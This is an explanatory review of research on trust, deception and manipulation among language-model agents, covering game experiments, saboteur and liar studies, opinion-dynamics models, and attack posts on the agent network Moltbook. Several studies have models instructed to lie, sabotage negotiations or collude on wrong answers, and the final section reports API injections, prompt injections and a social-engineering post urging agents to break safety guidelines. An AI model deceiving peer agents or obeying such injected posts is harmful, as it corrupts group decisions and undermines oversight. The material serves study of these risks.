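When D was reliable, the four larger models cut their checking by about 60 to 85 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by 41 per cent, a drop that Chen calls statistically significant in the main text but not in the appendix.

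Over 90 per cent of the reduction in GPT-5.1's checking came from checking A, B and C less. It had little room to check D less. Even without memory, it checked D's puzzle only about 0.2 times per game, since models tend to check the first two puzzles first. A, B and C were reliable too, so the agents seem to have learned to trust the team, or the procedure, as much as D, the scripted partner.

To break trust that had already formed, Chen had D answer correctly in three games and wrongly in the next two. Opus's average number of checks rose from 1.33 to 2.51, and Sonnet's rose from 2.20 to 2.87. The failures reversed about a third of the earlier drop in Opus's checking and a fifth of the drop in Sonnet's. These averages include the three games before the failures, so they may understate the increase.

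A failure in the first game comes before any trust has formed, so it can only delay trust or prevent it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went on checking as much as if it had no memory, even though D was right in the next ten games. Chen writes that checking generally stayed well above the level for a reliable D, but Sonnet's figures for the two cases are practically the same (2.19 and 2.20).

### How much trust comes back

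In each 11-game series with failures, models checked D less as it proved reliable again, but by the end most still checked it more than they checked a D that had always been reliable. With an always reliable D, checking fell to its lower level within a few games, so trust recovered more slowly than it formed.

Over the ten correct games after an early failure, Opus still made 78 per cent of the reduction it would have made for a reliable D, and GPT-5.1 made 68 per cent. Sonnet made the full reduction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. The series ended too early for us to say how long a full recovery would take.

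The timing of failures also mattered. Chen compared failures in games 1 and 2 with failures in games 1 and 5. After the consecutive failures, Sonnet directed 57 per cent of its checks at D, compared with 24 per cent when the failures were apart. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that simply counted failures should have been at least as suspicious when they were apart, since the last failure was more recent.

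Chen suggests that this happens because the agents carry a short written summary from game to game. An agent can easily condense two failures in a row into "D is unreliable", while two scattered failures may look like accidents. That is plausible, but Chen didn't test it by editing the summaries. Consecutive failures changed whom Opus and Sonnet checked, but the total number of checks per game was almost the same in both cases (2.23 and 2.27 for Opus, 2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet).

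It is less clear whether a good record protects an agent that later fails. In the last three games, Opus directed 39 per cent of its checks at D if the two failures had come after three correct games, and 55 per cent if they had come at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.1 directed 92 per cent of its checks at D after the later failures and 82 per cent after the early ones, and Gemini directed 43 and 21 per cent. Chen concludes that for these two models, betraying an established record does more lasting damage. But D also had three fewer games to recover when the failures came later, which could explain the difference. It can't explain Opus's result, because Opus directed a smaller share of its checks at D despite the shorter recovery.

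In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) note that repairing trust among people depends on the type of violation and how the offender responds. Chen's experiment varied neither factor, and D never apologised or explained itself.

### How much checking is too much?

GPT-5.1, which checked least, had the highest score under every failure schedule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. In the series with failures, 99 per cent of the Flash agents that died did so because nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. However, the ranking depends on this game's payoffs, which heavily penalise waiting. More caution might have raised scores if a wrong password had killed the whole team.

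Losing trust can also lower agents' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per agent per game when D was reliable and 1.92 when D failed twice early on. Some of that drop must come from the wrong answers rather than the loss of trust, since a wrong answer can kill any agent that relies on it.

Chen's game has no calculated optimum, so it doesn't show exactly when an agent checks too much. Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios in which an agent makes three successive decisions about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner, and they computed the choice with the lowest expected cost at each step. Six of the seven models they tried ran a test that they should have skipped, because it cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046.

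Some of the models were newer than Chen's. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three steps in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, while the others did so in 56.5 to 81.5 per cent. In one scenario, an agent should keep a basic contract if its partner succeeds and move to a performance contract if the partner fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they paid for too much in both cases. As in Chen's game, the partners were unreliable rather than deceptive.

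### When innocent teammates lose trust

If an agent stops believing an honest agent because a different agent lied, the society loses an honest source. Chen finds that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrate their suspicion on D, while Opus and Sonnet recheck the whole team. Chen bases this on the share of checks directed at D, compared with the version without memory.

A better way to tell whether D's failure harmed innocent agents is to compare what happened to them with what would have happened if D had never failed. Multiplying Chen's averages by the shares gives a rough estimate of the extra checks after one early failure.

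| Model | Extra checks on D | Extra checks on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Each tested agent has two innocent teammates and an unreliable one, D, so an agent that became equally suspicious of all three would add about twice as many checks on the innocent pair as on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini did roughly this. GPT-5.1 focused on D, but it also checked its innocent teammates more than before. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks focused in Chen's analysis because, without memory, it directed only 3 per cent of its checks at D. That share rose to 27.5 per cent after the failure, still slightly below the third that D would receive if checks were spread evenly.

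The label for the Claude models also depends on the failures. After D failed twice in a row early on, the models directed all of their extra checks at D, and they checked the other teammates less than they would have if D had been reliable.

These estimates come from small samples, with only five series per model for the reliable D. Some of the extra checks may not reflect distrust of innocent agents. After a password fails, agents know that some answer was wrong but not whose, so it makes sense to check several. Games also last longer when agents hesitate, which gives them more time to check everyone.

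Cooperation can also collapse without much loss of trust. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of identical models play a stag hunt, in which cooperating earns 4 if enough agents do it and nothing otherwise, while playing safe always earns 2. A program secretly reversed some agents' choices and wrote new justifications for the reversed choices. In groups of five that needed three cooperators, the success rate fell from 97 per cent with one reversed agent to 12 per cent with four. With four reversed agents, the success rate would have been 78 per cent if the agents' original choices had counted.

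Most of the collapse was therefore mechanical, because reversing four of the five agents' choices leaves only one cooperator even if all five choose to cooperate. The honest agents also gradually became less cooperative, which affected innocent peers because an agent in this game can only cooperate with the whole group or with nobody. The game carried out the reversed choices, so the reports of what happened were accurate, and the honest agents were reacting to defection rather than to lies, apart from the invented justifications.

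### Hidden traitors

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) describes an early test in which agents actually lie. Ten agents play a game. Three are traitors who know each other, and the other seven, called the faithful, know only how many traitors there are. Each night, the traitors eliminate one faithful agent. Each day, the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate someone, and the game reveals that agent's role. The faithful win if they eliminate every traitor, and the traitors win if there are as many of them as there are faithful.

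Curvo instructed traitors to deceive and faithful agents to be honest, and ran ten games with each of three models. In each game, all ten agents used the same model.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traitors who survived** | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| **Faithful votes cast against a traitor** | 56% | 55% | 10% |
| **Agreement among the faithful** | 83% | 73% | 58% |

GPT-4o's traitors almost always survived, and its faithful agents voted for them only 10 per cent of the time, much less often than if they had voted at random. On the first day, when six faithful agents and three traitors are left, a faithful agent voting at random would pick a traitor 37.5 per cent of the time. If the first vote eliminates a faithful agent, that chance rises to 50 per cent on the second day. GPT-4o's faithful agents cast nine in ten of their votes against innocent peers, compared with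 a little under half for the other models.

Curvo suggests that as models improve, their ability to deceive may grow faster than their ability to detect deception. Three models are weak evidence for that, particularly as DeepSeek-V3 isn't clearly less capable than GPT-4o. Because all the agents in each group ran on the same model, the results also don't show whether GPT-4o is good at deceiving, easily deceived, or both. Curvo describes the experiments as a demonstration of the method.

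The game provides little evidence of how trust changes. Curvo infers trust from votes and calls a trust network stable if agents keep voting the same way. This stability measure and the frequency of changed votes add up to exactly 1 for all three models, so they contain the same information. Agents also have to change their votes once the player they voted against has been eliminated. DeepSeek-V3's faithful agents agreed most often and also changed their votes most often, in 97 per cent of cases, possibly because they kept eliminating their targets. Every agent has to accuse someone, so a vote against an innocent agent doesn't prove that trust in it has fallen. Eliminated agents don't return, so trust has no chance to recover.

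### Later tests with a hidden saboteur

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), agents interact for longer, with five parties negotiating 20 projects in succession. Each deal needs four votes. One party is again instructed to deceive, here about its aims. It secretly wants every negotiation to fail and must justify its votes with reasons that fit its cover. After each negotiation, every agent updates a trust score for each other party, on a scale from 0 to 1 and starting at 0.5. The agents don't keep the transcripts, so the scores are their only record of what they learned.

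By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments. The faithful agents in *The Traitors* did far worse, but they had only a few votes before the game ended and no earlier games to learn from.

Sarker and colleagues also mixed models within groups. Honest agents identified a saboteur running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96.6 to 98.8 per cent of assessments, and one running on Grok 4.1 Fast in 89.2 to 96.0 per cent. In the main setting, honest Grok agents detected the Gemini saboteur 9.5 percentage points more often than the Grok saboteur. Grok's lower score in all-Grok groups was therefore partly due to the saboteur's skill at deception. Curvo's design couldn't separate a model's skill at deceiving from its skill at detecting deception.

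Changes in the scores depended on how they were calculated. In one method, agents reported good and bad behaviour and a program computed the mean of a Beta distribution, much as in the formula Birch used for Alder, giving older evidence less weight. Trust in the honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while trust in the saboteur stayed near 0.5. The agents noticed the saboteur mainly because it failed to earn trust. When Gemini agents chose their own criteria, they lowered the saboteur's score to about 0.2. Grok agents using their own criteria, without advice on how to use the scores, raised the saboteur's score to 0.62, though they still trusted the honest parties more.

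In one case, agents distrusted honest parties. Some honest agents had instructions to bargain hard and hold out for better terms, which can look like sabotage. When Gemini agents scored their peers with a fixed list of criteria, such as how often a party's rejection sank a deal, they ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10 per cent of comparisons. When they voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer. The saboteur never reforms, so this experiment doesn't test recovery either.

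### Trust learned through training

Agents can also learn whom to trust through changes to the model itself. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simplified New York where 150 Blue agents try to reach a destination and 100 Red agents try to steer them past billboards. Nobody knows who is Red. Both kinds start from Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

After each round, the researchers classed the agents' behaviour as desirable or undesirable, used a larger model to generate more examples, and trained the agents to make the desirable behaviour more likely. They repeated this ten times. Blue agents therefore learned a general way of responding to advice, rather than distrust of a particular Red agent that had misled them.

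Before training, 46.0 per cent of Blue agents reached their destination. This share was highest in the tenth round, at 57.3 per cent. The share that passed a billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7 per cent. Sinha and colleagues see a persistent trade-off, because the most completed journeys and the fewest billboard visits came in different rounds.

The evidence for a trade-off between resistance and success is weak. With 150 agents, the improvement from 46.0 to 57.3 per cent is an increase from 69 agents to 86. Differences of several points between rounds could easily arise by chance, so different rounds might score best on each aim even if the two never conflicted. During the journeys, resistance and success went together: 63.0 per cent of agents arrived and 49.1 per cent passed a billboard under weak attacks, compared with 31.4 per cent and 98.3 per cent under strong attacks.

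In later rounds, Blue agents also followed more of each other's good advice, while still rejecting over 90 per cent of Red suggestions when they first heard them. Their trust in innocent peers rose, so training didn't protect them by making them suspicious of everyone.

Of the Blue agents that rejected their first harmful suggestion, 84.6 per cent later gave in. Agents that met one Red agent passed a billboard in 56.6 per cent of cases, compared with 94.8 per cent after several Red contacts. But a lost agent meets more Red agents and also passes more places, so the contacts may not have caused all the difference. Sinha and colleagues count every visit to a billboard and report no runs without Red agents, so we don't know how many Blue agents would have passed one anyway.

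The Red agents use both deception and manipulation. Their misleading advice about routes creates false beliefs. They also repeat suggestions until the other agent gives in, which adds no evidence and may exploit that agent's weak grasp of its own goal. Sinha and colleagues later classified the attacks by features of the logs. Repeated suggestions were the most common attack, and 93.9 per cent of their targets passed a billboard, compared with 61.8 per cent for misleading advice that sounded helpful. But even the agents that only repeated suggestions hid what they wanted, so this comparison doesn't test manipulation without deception.

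### Broken promises and true flattery

None of these studies tracks trust after a broken promise. The closest evidence is from *When Agents Lie*, in which agents announced their actions before choosing them. Shi and colleagues found that in mixed groups, some models treated the announcements as binding and others did not. This led to payoff differences of up to 5 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. If the agents that lost out had learned to discount the announcements, we would expect the gap to shrink. But payoffs are only indirect evidence of trust, because an agent may stop believing a promise without finding a better response.

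None of the studies tests manipulation that leaves beliefs true, either. Suppose Cedar realises that Alder's accurate praise was meant to stop Cedar from checking Alder's reports. Alder hasn't lied and its reports have all been right, so an agent that tracks only honesty or accuracy has no reason to trust it less. We don't know whether language-model agents would trust Alder less. Chen's measure counts the checks that agents no longer make, so it would record successful flattery as growing trust.

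### Is it only role-play?

Trust in a game, like deception in a game, may not carry over to ordinary work. A model told that it is in a deadly escape room may just be acting as a wary survivor would in a story. This doubt is strongest for *The Traitors*, because its rules also forced every agent to accuse someone.

Chen's agents had no instruction to trust or distrust D, and their checking depended on D's record. One Opus agent justified its decision by citing the "perfectly reliable coordination pattern" of earlier games. Checks cost coins, so trust affected what the agents spent as well as what they said. But the coins were also fictional, and a model playing a sensible survivor would behave the same way. Chen therefore claims only that the behaviour meets an operational definition of trust.

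Sarker and colleagues compared agents' recorded trust scores with their later choices. Among offers that were good enough for the voter, agents accepted those from parties they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from parties they distrusted. But without advice on how to use them, the scores did not significantly increase the number of deals, even when they correctly identified the saboteur.

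The researchers then gave Grok agents the scores that other Grok agents had formed without advice, and added instructions for using them. In the setting with fewer hard bargainers, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, although the scores were the same. Giving every party the same score, or random scores, didn't reproduce the gains. The recorded scores therefore contained useful information, but how much the agents acted on it depended on the instructions. Advice made little difference to Gemini agents, so a high trust score may mean different things in different models.

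A disposition should also carry over to other tasks. None of these studies measures the same agents' trust in two different tasks, and *When Agents Lie* gives some reason to doubt that it would stay the same, since a model's honesty varied widely from game to game.

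## How do deception and manipulation change what a group believes?

If Alder misleads Birch, Birch may pass the error on to Cedar, and Cedar may repeat it to Birch, which mistakes the repetition for confirmation. Researchers often use the DeGroot model to follow an opinion through a group. Each agent holds a number, such as the probability of some event, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of all the agents' numbers, including its own. The weights represent how much the agent trusts each source, and they add up to 1.

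Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation* that the model ignores uncertainty about the source and the message, and that its agents have no theory of mind. But it separates two ways of influencing a group. A lie about the topic changes one of the numbers being averaged, while manipulation can change the weights.

### A lie and a shift of trust

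Suppose the three purchasing agents are estimating the probability that the carton supplier will open a warehouse nearby. Alder starts at 0.5, and Birch and Cedar start at 0. Each agent gives a weight of 1/3 to every estimate, including its own. After one round, all three estimates are (0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.167, and further rounds don't change them.

If Alder instead reports 1, and from then on averages as though 1 had been its real opinion, the group settles at 0.333. If Alder repeats the lie in every round, Birch and Cedar move to 0.333, 0.556, 0.704 and eventually to 1, because they keep moving towards Alder's report, which never changes.

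Now suppose that Alder reports its honest 0.5 but flatters Cedar, so Cedar raises its weight on Alder to 2/3 and leaves 1/6 each for Birch and itself. Where the group settles depends on each agent's influence, which is the share its starting opinion has in the consensus. An agent's influence is the sum of the weights it receives, each multiplied by the influence of the agent that gives it. Each agent gives Birch and Cedar equal weight, so they have the same influence, *v*. Alder's influence, *a*, is *a*/3 from itself, 2*v*/3 from Cedar and *v*/3 from Birch, which gives *a* = 1.5*v*. Since the three influences add up to 1, Alder has 3/7 and the others have 2/7 each.

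| What Alder does | Opinion it starts from | Its influence | Group settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| **Lies about the warehouse** | 1 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| **Flatters Cedar** | 0.5 | 3/7 | 0.214 |
| **Both** | 1 | 3/7 | 0.429 |

The flattery also changes what Birch believes, although nobody flattered Birch and its weights haven't changed. But flattery moves the group only if Alder's opinion differs from the others'. If all three had started at 0, they would have stayed there whatever Cedar thought of Alder.

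Deception can also change the weights, so a change in them isn't always manipulation. For example, Alder could falsely claim that it predicted the supplier's last three openings. This would be deception about Alder rather than about the warehouse, but it would affect the weights. The model also can't represent misleading truths, because its messages are only numbers. If Alder misled Birch with selected facts, the model would only show Birch sincerely reporting a new opinion.

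### When agents pay for trust

In this example, Alder gains Cedar's extra trust without any effort. *Trust and Manipulation in Social Networks* (Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2016) extends the DeGroot model so that an agent can spend effort to make another agent trust it more before they average their opinions. An effort of α changes the target's weight on that agent from *w* to (*w* + α) / (1 + α) and divides the target's other weights by 1 + α. An effort of 1 therefore raises a weight of 1/3 to 2/3 and cuts the other two weights to 1/6, as in Cedar's case.

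Manipulation can help a group reach agreement. Suppose there are two camps of agents, and each gives 10 per cent of its trust to the other. The gap between their opinions shrinks by 20 per cent per round, so it takes 21 rounds to fall below a hundredth of its original size. If one camp gets the other to raise its share to 40 per cent, the gap halves every round, so it takes only seven rounds. If agents instead win trust within their own camps, so that each camp gives the other only 5 per cent, it takes 44 rounds.

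Förster and colleagues find this pattern more generally. In societies whose members mostly trust their own kind, manipulation speeds up convergence if it makes the society less inward-looking and slows it down if it makes the society more so. It can even lead groups that previously ignored each other to agree. The target of manipulation may also gain influence. If Alder listens mainly to Birch, and Birch is manipulated into moving trust from Cedar to Alder, Birch gains part of the influence that this trust gives Alder.

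The group can become more or less accurate, depending on who gains influence. If the agents' opening estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, the expected squared error of the consensus is the sum of each agent's squared error multiplied by its influence squared. Suppose Alder's squared error is 1 and the others' are 4 each. With equal influence, the consensus error is (1 + 4 + 4) / 9 = 1, and it falls to 0.84 after the flattery. If Alder's squared error is instead 4 and the others' are 1 each, the flattery raises the consensus error from 0.67 to 0.90.

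Förster and colleagues conclude that manipulation reduces misinformation if it takes a fair amount of effort and shifts influence from agents that had too much, given the quality of their information, to agents that had too little. The effort probably matters because it keeps the shifts small. If a well-informed Alder gained all the influence, the error would rise back to 1, because the group would ignore everything Birch and Cedar know.

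This result makes it harder to define manipulation by its harm, since Alder can manipulate Cedar and leave the whole group better informed. But Alder has no particular reason to manipulate only when it knows more than the others.

### Propaganda in the reputation game

Unlike DeGroot agents, agents in the reputation game judge whether a report is credible. Enßlin and colleagues tested how well this protects them from propaganda. Red tells Black, Cyan and Yellow 75 times that it has made 1,000 honest statements and told no lies. It never blushes, and all the other agents are completely honest. Red's reputation starts at 0.2 with Black, 0.5 with Cyan and 0.8 with Yellow.

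Agents that don't check for exaggeration soon come to regard Red as very honest. Among ordinary agents, which do check, the propaganda backfires at first, and Black and Cyan trust Red even less than before. After five rounds their trust starts to rise, because Red's extravagant claims have inflated the surprise scales they use to detect lies. The effect is strongest in Black, the most sceptical agent, because its low opinion of Red made the claims more surprising and so inflated its scale the most.

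This trust fades once the agents have absorbed the claim, because repeating it tells them nothing new and they still count most of the repetitions as lies. Red's reputation then falls again with all three. To prevent this, Red would have to keep making bigger claims.

The self-praise is deceptive because it gives the others a false belief about Red, and manipulative because the repetition exploits their adaptable scales. We can partly tell the two apart here because the first few messages made the same false claim as the later ones but only lowered Black and Cyan's trust in Red. The claim began to persuade them when their lie detection failed.

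In another run, the three receivers told each other honestly what they thought of Red after each message. Cyan and Yellow came to trust each other and distrust Red. But Black fell out with both of them, although it had a high reputation at first. These disagreements inflated its scale further, so it believed Red even more than when it had nobody to talk to. When the researchers gave Black a better theory of mind, it wavered for a while, then recognised the propaganda and convinced the other two. Honest conversation protected some of the agents, but the researchers ran each set-up only once, and another run might have isolated a different agent or none.

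Well-targeted lies can also stop a group from learning by pulling receivers back towards what they already believed, so the group's opinion changes little. In one run, Cyan's reputation rose strongly when Red was an ordinary liar, but not when Red could target its lies better.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agents that listen to each other tend to agree, but they can agree on something false. In a run with uncritical agents, opinions of how honest the agent Cyan was converged well below the true value of 0.8, and the agents were confident enough to practically rule out that value. Even Cyan, which always knew whether it was lying, largely adopted the group's opinion of its honesty.

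Kainz and colleagues studied this difference in a larger version of the game. They ran 100 simulations with 50 agents, whose honesty was spread evenly from 0 to 1. All the agents were of the ordinary kind, so the study involves frequent lying but no special manipulative strategy. Two quantities describe an agent at the end of a run:

- **Informedness** compares its beliefs with the truth. For each agent *k*, it multiplies (believed honesty of *k* − ½) by (true honesty of *k* − ½), and adds up the results.
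- **Agreement** does the same with two agents' beliefs. It multiplies (first agent's belief about *k* − ½) by (second agent's belief about *k* − ½), and again adds up the results.

Suppose Alder is honest in 20 per cent of its messages, but Birch and Cedar both put its honesty at 0.9. These estimates add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to their agreement and reduce the informedness of each by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

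Only very honest agents with fairly honest contacts reached the highest levels of agreement. This makes sense, because others can adopt an agent's opinion only if the agent reveals it and they believe it. But having honest contacts did not make agents better informed. The very dishonest agents were the best informed, slightly ahead of the very honest ones.

Kainz and colleagues explain this by how the agents construct lies. A liar has to guess what its target believes, which is hard when the target almost never states its real opinion. Lies told to such an agent are often based on wrong guesses, so it detects them more easily. Very honest agents get some of the same protection when nobody believes them, since the others then misjudge what they think. If this is right, a habitual liar can cause errors in the group's beliefs while being one of its best-informed members.

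The measure of informedness favors extreme opinions, even when they are less accurate. An agent that knew everyone's honesty exactly would score about 4.2, while one that rated every mostly honest agent at 1 and every mostly dishonest agent at 0 would score about 6.3. An agent with no opinion about a peer gets zero for that peer. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how extreme the agents' opinions were, or how many peers they knew, rather than how accurate those opinions were. The agreement score also favors extreme opinions, because two agents that both rate everyone at exactly 0.5 agree completely but score zero.

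Groups of language models can also change their opinions without making better decisions, even when no agent lies. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions and then reconsidered, either alone or after reading their peers' reasoning. On questions where the agents had disagreed, 42.2 per cent of their individual answers were correct when they reconsidered alone, and 45.9 per cent when they read their peers' reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was correct 77.35 per cent of the time in both cases. For example, if three of the five agents are right and the other two join them, individual accuracy rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but the majority answer stays the same.

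Majorities can also prevent corrections. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct an error independently, and that debates succeeded when agents could overturn a wrong consensus. A dishonest member may therefore need to persuade a majority of honest members only briefly, if pressure from that majority then prevents the group from correcting the error.

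### A few liars among language models

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how far persistent liars can shift a group's beliefs. In *Believed but Not Said*, ten copies of a language model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, such as the city where a painter was born. In each discussion, zero, one or three of the copies argued for a single false answer throughout, like the committed agents in the Deceiver's Game. The other agents had no warning and no instruction to check facts. After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent for its answer in a separate exchange that its peers couldn't see.

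The experiment used six models and 143 questions, chosen so that the models rarely gave the false answer on their own. Without a liar, only 0.6 per cent of agents held the false answer at the end. With one liar, 44.8 per cent of the nine honest agents did, and with three liars, 60.5 per cent of the remaining seven did, so most of the increase came from the first liar. The models varied widely, and knowing the correct answer didn't protect them. On one set of questions, two models each knew 85 per cent of the answers beforehand. With three liars present, one ended up with the false answer on 25 per cent of the facts it had known, and the other on 80 per cent.

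When these groups contained three liars, about 80 per cent of the eventual conversions had happened by the fourth round, and the number of converted agents then levelled off. Some agents kept the true answer however often they heard the false one. In the DeGroot model, by contrast, one agent that never changes its opinion eventually converts everyone who listens to it, directly or indirectly.

Honest agents gave each other surprisingly little protection against a liar. When Huang and colleagues paired one liar with a single honest agent, 45.6 per cent of the honest agents ended up with the false answer, compared with 39.3 per cent on the same questions in groups of ten. This difference was not statistically significant, even though the liar wrote half the messages in the pairs and only a tenth in the larger groups.

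One reason may be that once agents adopt the false answer, they spread it themselves. With three liars present, an agent that didn't yet hold the false answer had a 9 per cent chance of adopting it in the next round if no honest peer had adopted it, and a 66 per cent chance if five or more had. The same trend appeared in all six models. It fits this explanation, but it could also arise because agents are probably easier to mislead on some questions. On those questions, many agents would already have switched and the rest would be likely to follow, even if they ignored each other.

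The experiment varied the number of liars, so it is about deception. But in every version, all the liars repeated their claim whenever the topic came up, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the false answer itself and how much from repetition. Repetition adds no evidence and may exploit a weakness in how the models reason.

### Changing minds or winning the vote

A dishonest member can harm a group's decision more than its members' beliefs, or harm the beliefs more. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Persuasion from Within* that one member built to mislead a group of four cut the accuracy of the honest agents' majority answer from 69 to 25 per cent. In a separate game about agreeing on a position, such a member cut the rate of consensus from 46 to 14 per cent.

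In *MADBench* (2026), by contrast, honest agents rarely changed their minds. Three of five debaters colluded on a wrong answer and steered the final result in 28.3 per cent of cases, but at most 3.3 per cent of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Three colluding debaters would always win a simple majority vote, so the final result presumably wasn't decided by one.

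| Experiment | Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Result with dishonest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Huang and colleagues** | 9 | 1 (10%) | 44.8% of honest agents privately held the false answer |
| **Huang and colleagues** | 7 | 3 (30%) | 60.5% of honest agents privately held the false answer |
| **Ju and colleagues** | 3 | 1 (25%) | Majority answer of the honest agents correct in 25% of cases |
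| ***MADBench*** | 2 | 3 (60%) | Final answer steered in 28.3% of cases, with few honest agents converted |

The damage doesn't depend only on the share of dishonest agents, since the group with the largest share had the smallest change in beliefs. But the studies used different questions and procedures and measured different outcomes. Huang and colleagues never held a vote. Their average of 44.8 per cent could mean that about four out of nine honest agents were wrong on every question, in which case a majority of the honest agents would always be right. It could also mean that nearly all of them were wrong on almost half the questions and nearly all were right on the rest.

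Final accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) therefore proposes a harmful-revision rate, which is the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. For example, if 100 honest agents start with the right answer and 100 with a wrong one, and three then switch from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the harmful-revision rate is 75 per cent. *MADBench* instead measures the share of initially correct agents that switch to a wrong answer, which here is only 3 per cent. The harmful-revision rate can therefore be high even when few agents change their answers.

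Huang and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues (2025) in which misinformation spread further through networks with more connections between agents. We would expect this if agents unknowingly pass on a liar's claims, although they can also pass on corrections.

### Beliefs that don't appear in the conversation

Honest agents in Huang and colleagues' discussions often didn't report what they believed, whereas in the DeGroot model they always do. With three liars present, honest agents privately held the false answer after 51.6 per cent of their turns, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent. Most of the agents that had changed their minds ignored the false claim or responded to it vaguely.

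Psychologists who study conformity usually find the opposite in people, who may go along with a majority in public but keep their own opinion. But minorities tend to change people's private judgements more than their public behaviour, and Huang and colleagues compare their results to this effect.

The private question asked for an answer based on the agents' knowledge and on what the group had said, so the agents may only have been summarising the discussion. To check this, the researchers went back to the same points in the discussions and asked for the agents' own view. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent, so most of the agents gave the false answer as their own view.

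The results may somewhat exaggerate the gap between private and public answers. Agents can discuss a question without stating an answer, and an agent that agrees with a claim has less reason to respond than one that disagrees. The language model that classified the messages may also have missed implied endorsements. Still, judged by their conversations alone, these groups would have seemed much better informed than they were.

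The agents that still knew the truth rejected the false claim in only 61.9 per cent of their turns. In the rest, they ignored it, hedged or occasionally endorsed it. Undecided agents therefore heard the liars' answer more consistently than the correct one.

### False beliefs built from true statements

The liars in these discussions made a claim that was plainly false. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes how true statements alone can mislead a group into a false conclusion. The paper distinguishes agents that intend this from agents that sincerely draw the wrong conclusion and pass it on.

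Alder's six punctual deliveries show how this can happen even if the receiver reasons well from what it sees. Suppose Birch initially thinks the supplier is equally likely to have an on-time rate of 90 per cent or 60 per cent. Six punctual deliveries in a row are (0.9 / 0.6)⁶, or about 11.4, times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. If Birch treats the six as a fair sample, it now puts the probability of the higher rate at 92 per cent. With all ten records, including the four late deliveries, Birch would have put that probability at about 4 per cent.

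Birch may then pass this conclusion to Cedar in good faith. If Alder later hears it from Cedar and tells a fourth agent that two independent colleagues share this view, the fourth agent will count one biased selection of records as three sources.

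## What has been observed on a social network of AI agents?

Moltbook, launched on 28 January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Its agents have thousands of different owners, whereas researchers set up all the groups of agents described so far. Like the discussion forum Reddit, the site has communities for different topics, and each agent has a score called karma.

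Moltbook's agents mainly use OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetches a list of instructions from Moltbook and works through it. It checks the feed, may comment on a post or write its own, and then stops. An agent can therefore post all day without a prompt from its owner. But the owner writes the files that set the agent's personality and topics, and can tell it what to post at any time.

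Moltbook went offline within days because of a security breach, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Moltbook is still running. On 1 October it listed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 of them had a verified human owner, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents.

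Posting has also become more concentrated. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the posts from June to September, whereas the ten most active accounts wrote 6 per cent in the early, viral phase. Posts about security and the practical problems of running agents have largely replaced those about consciousness and religion. The studies of manipulation below cover at most the first six weeks, so their figures may not describe Moltbook as it is now.

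### The posts that drew most engagement

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents, from 28 January to 5 February. They searched the text for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 instances. Most (61.5 per cent) were "API injections", which try to get agents to send commands to online services. Another 31.9 per cent were social engineering, which works on the target's beliefs or motives. Only 3.7 per cent were prompt injections, which plant instructions in text that a language model reads.

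Social engineering drew the most engagement. The four highest-scoring posts all used it, including one that used the language of liberation to encourage agents to break their safety guidelines. Attack posts overall averaged a score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and received about twice as many comments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most effective attacks on Moltbook are social rather than technical.

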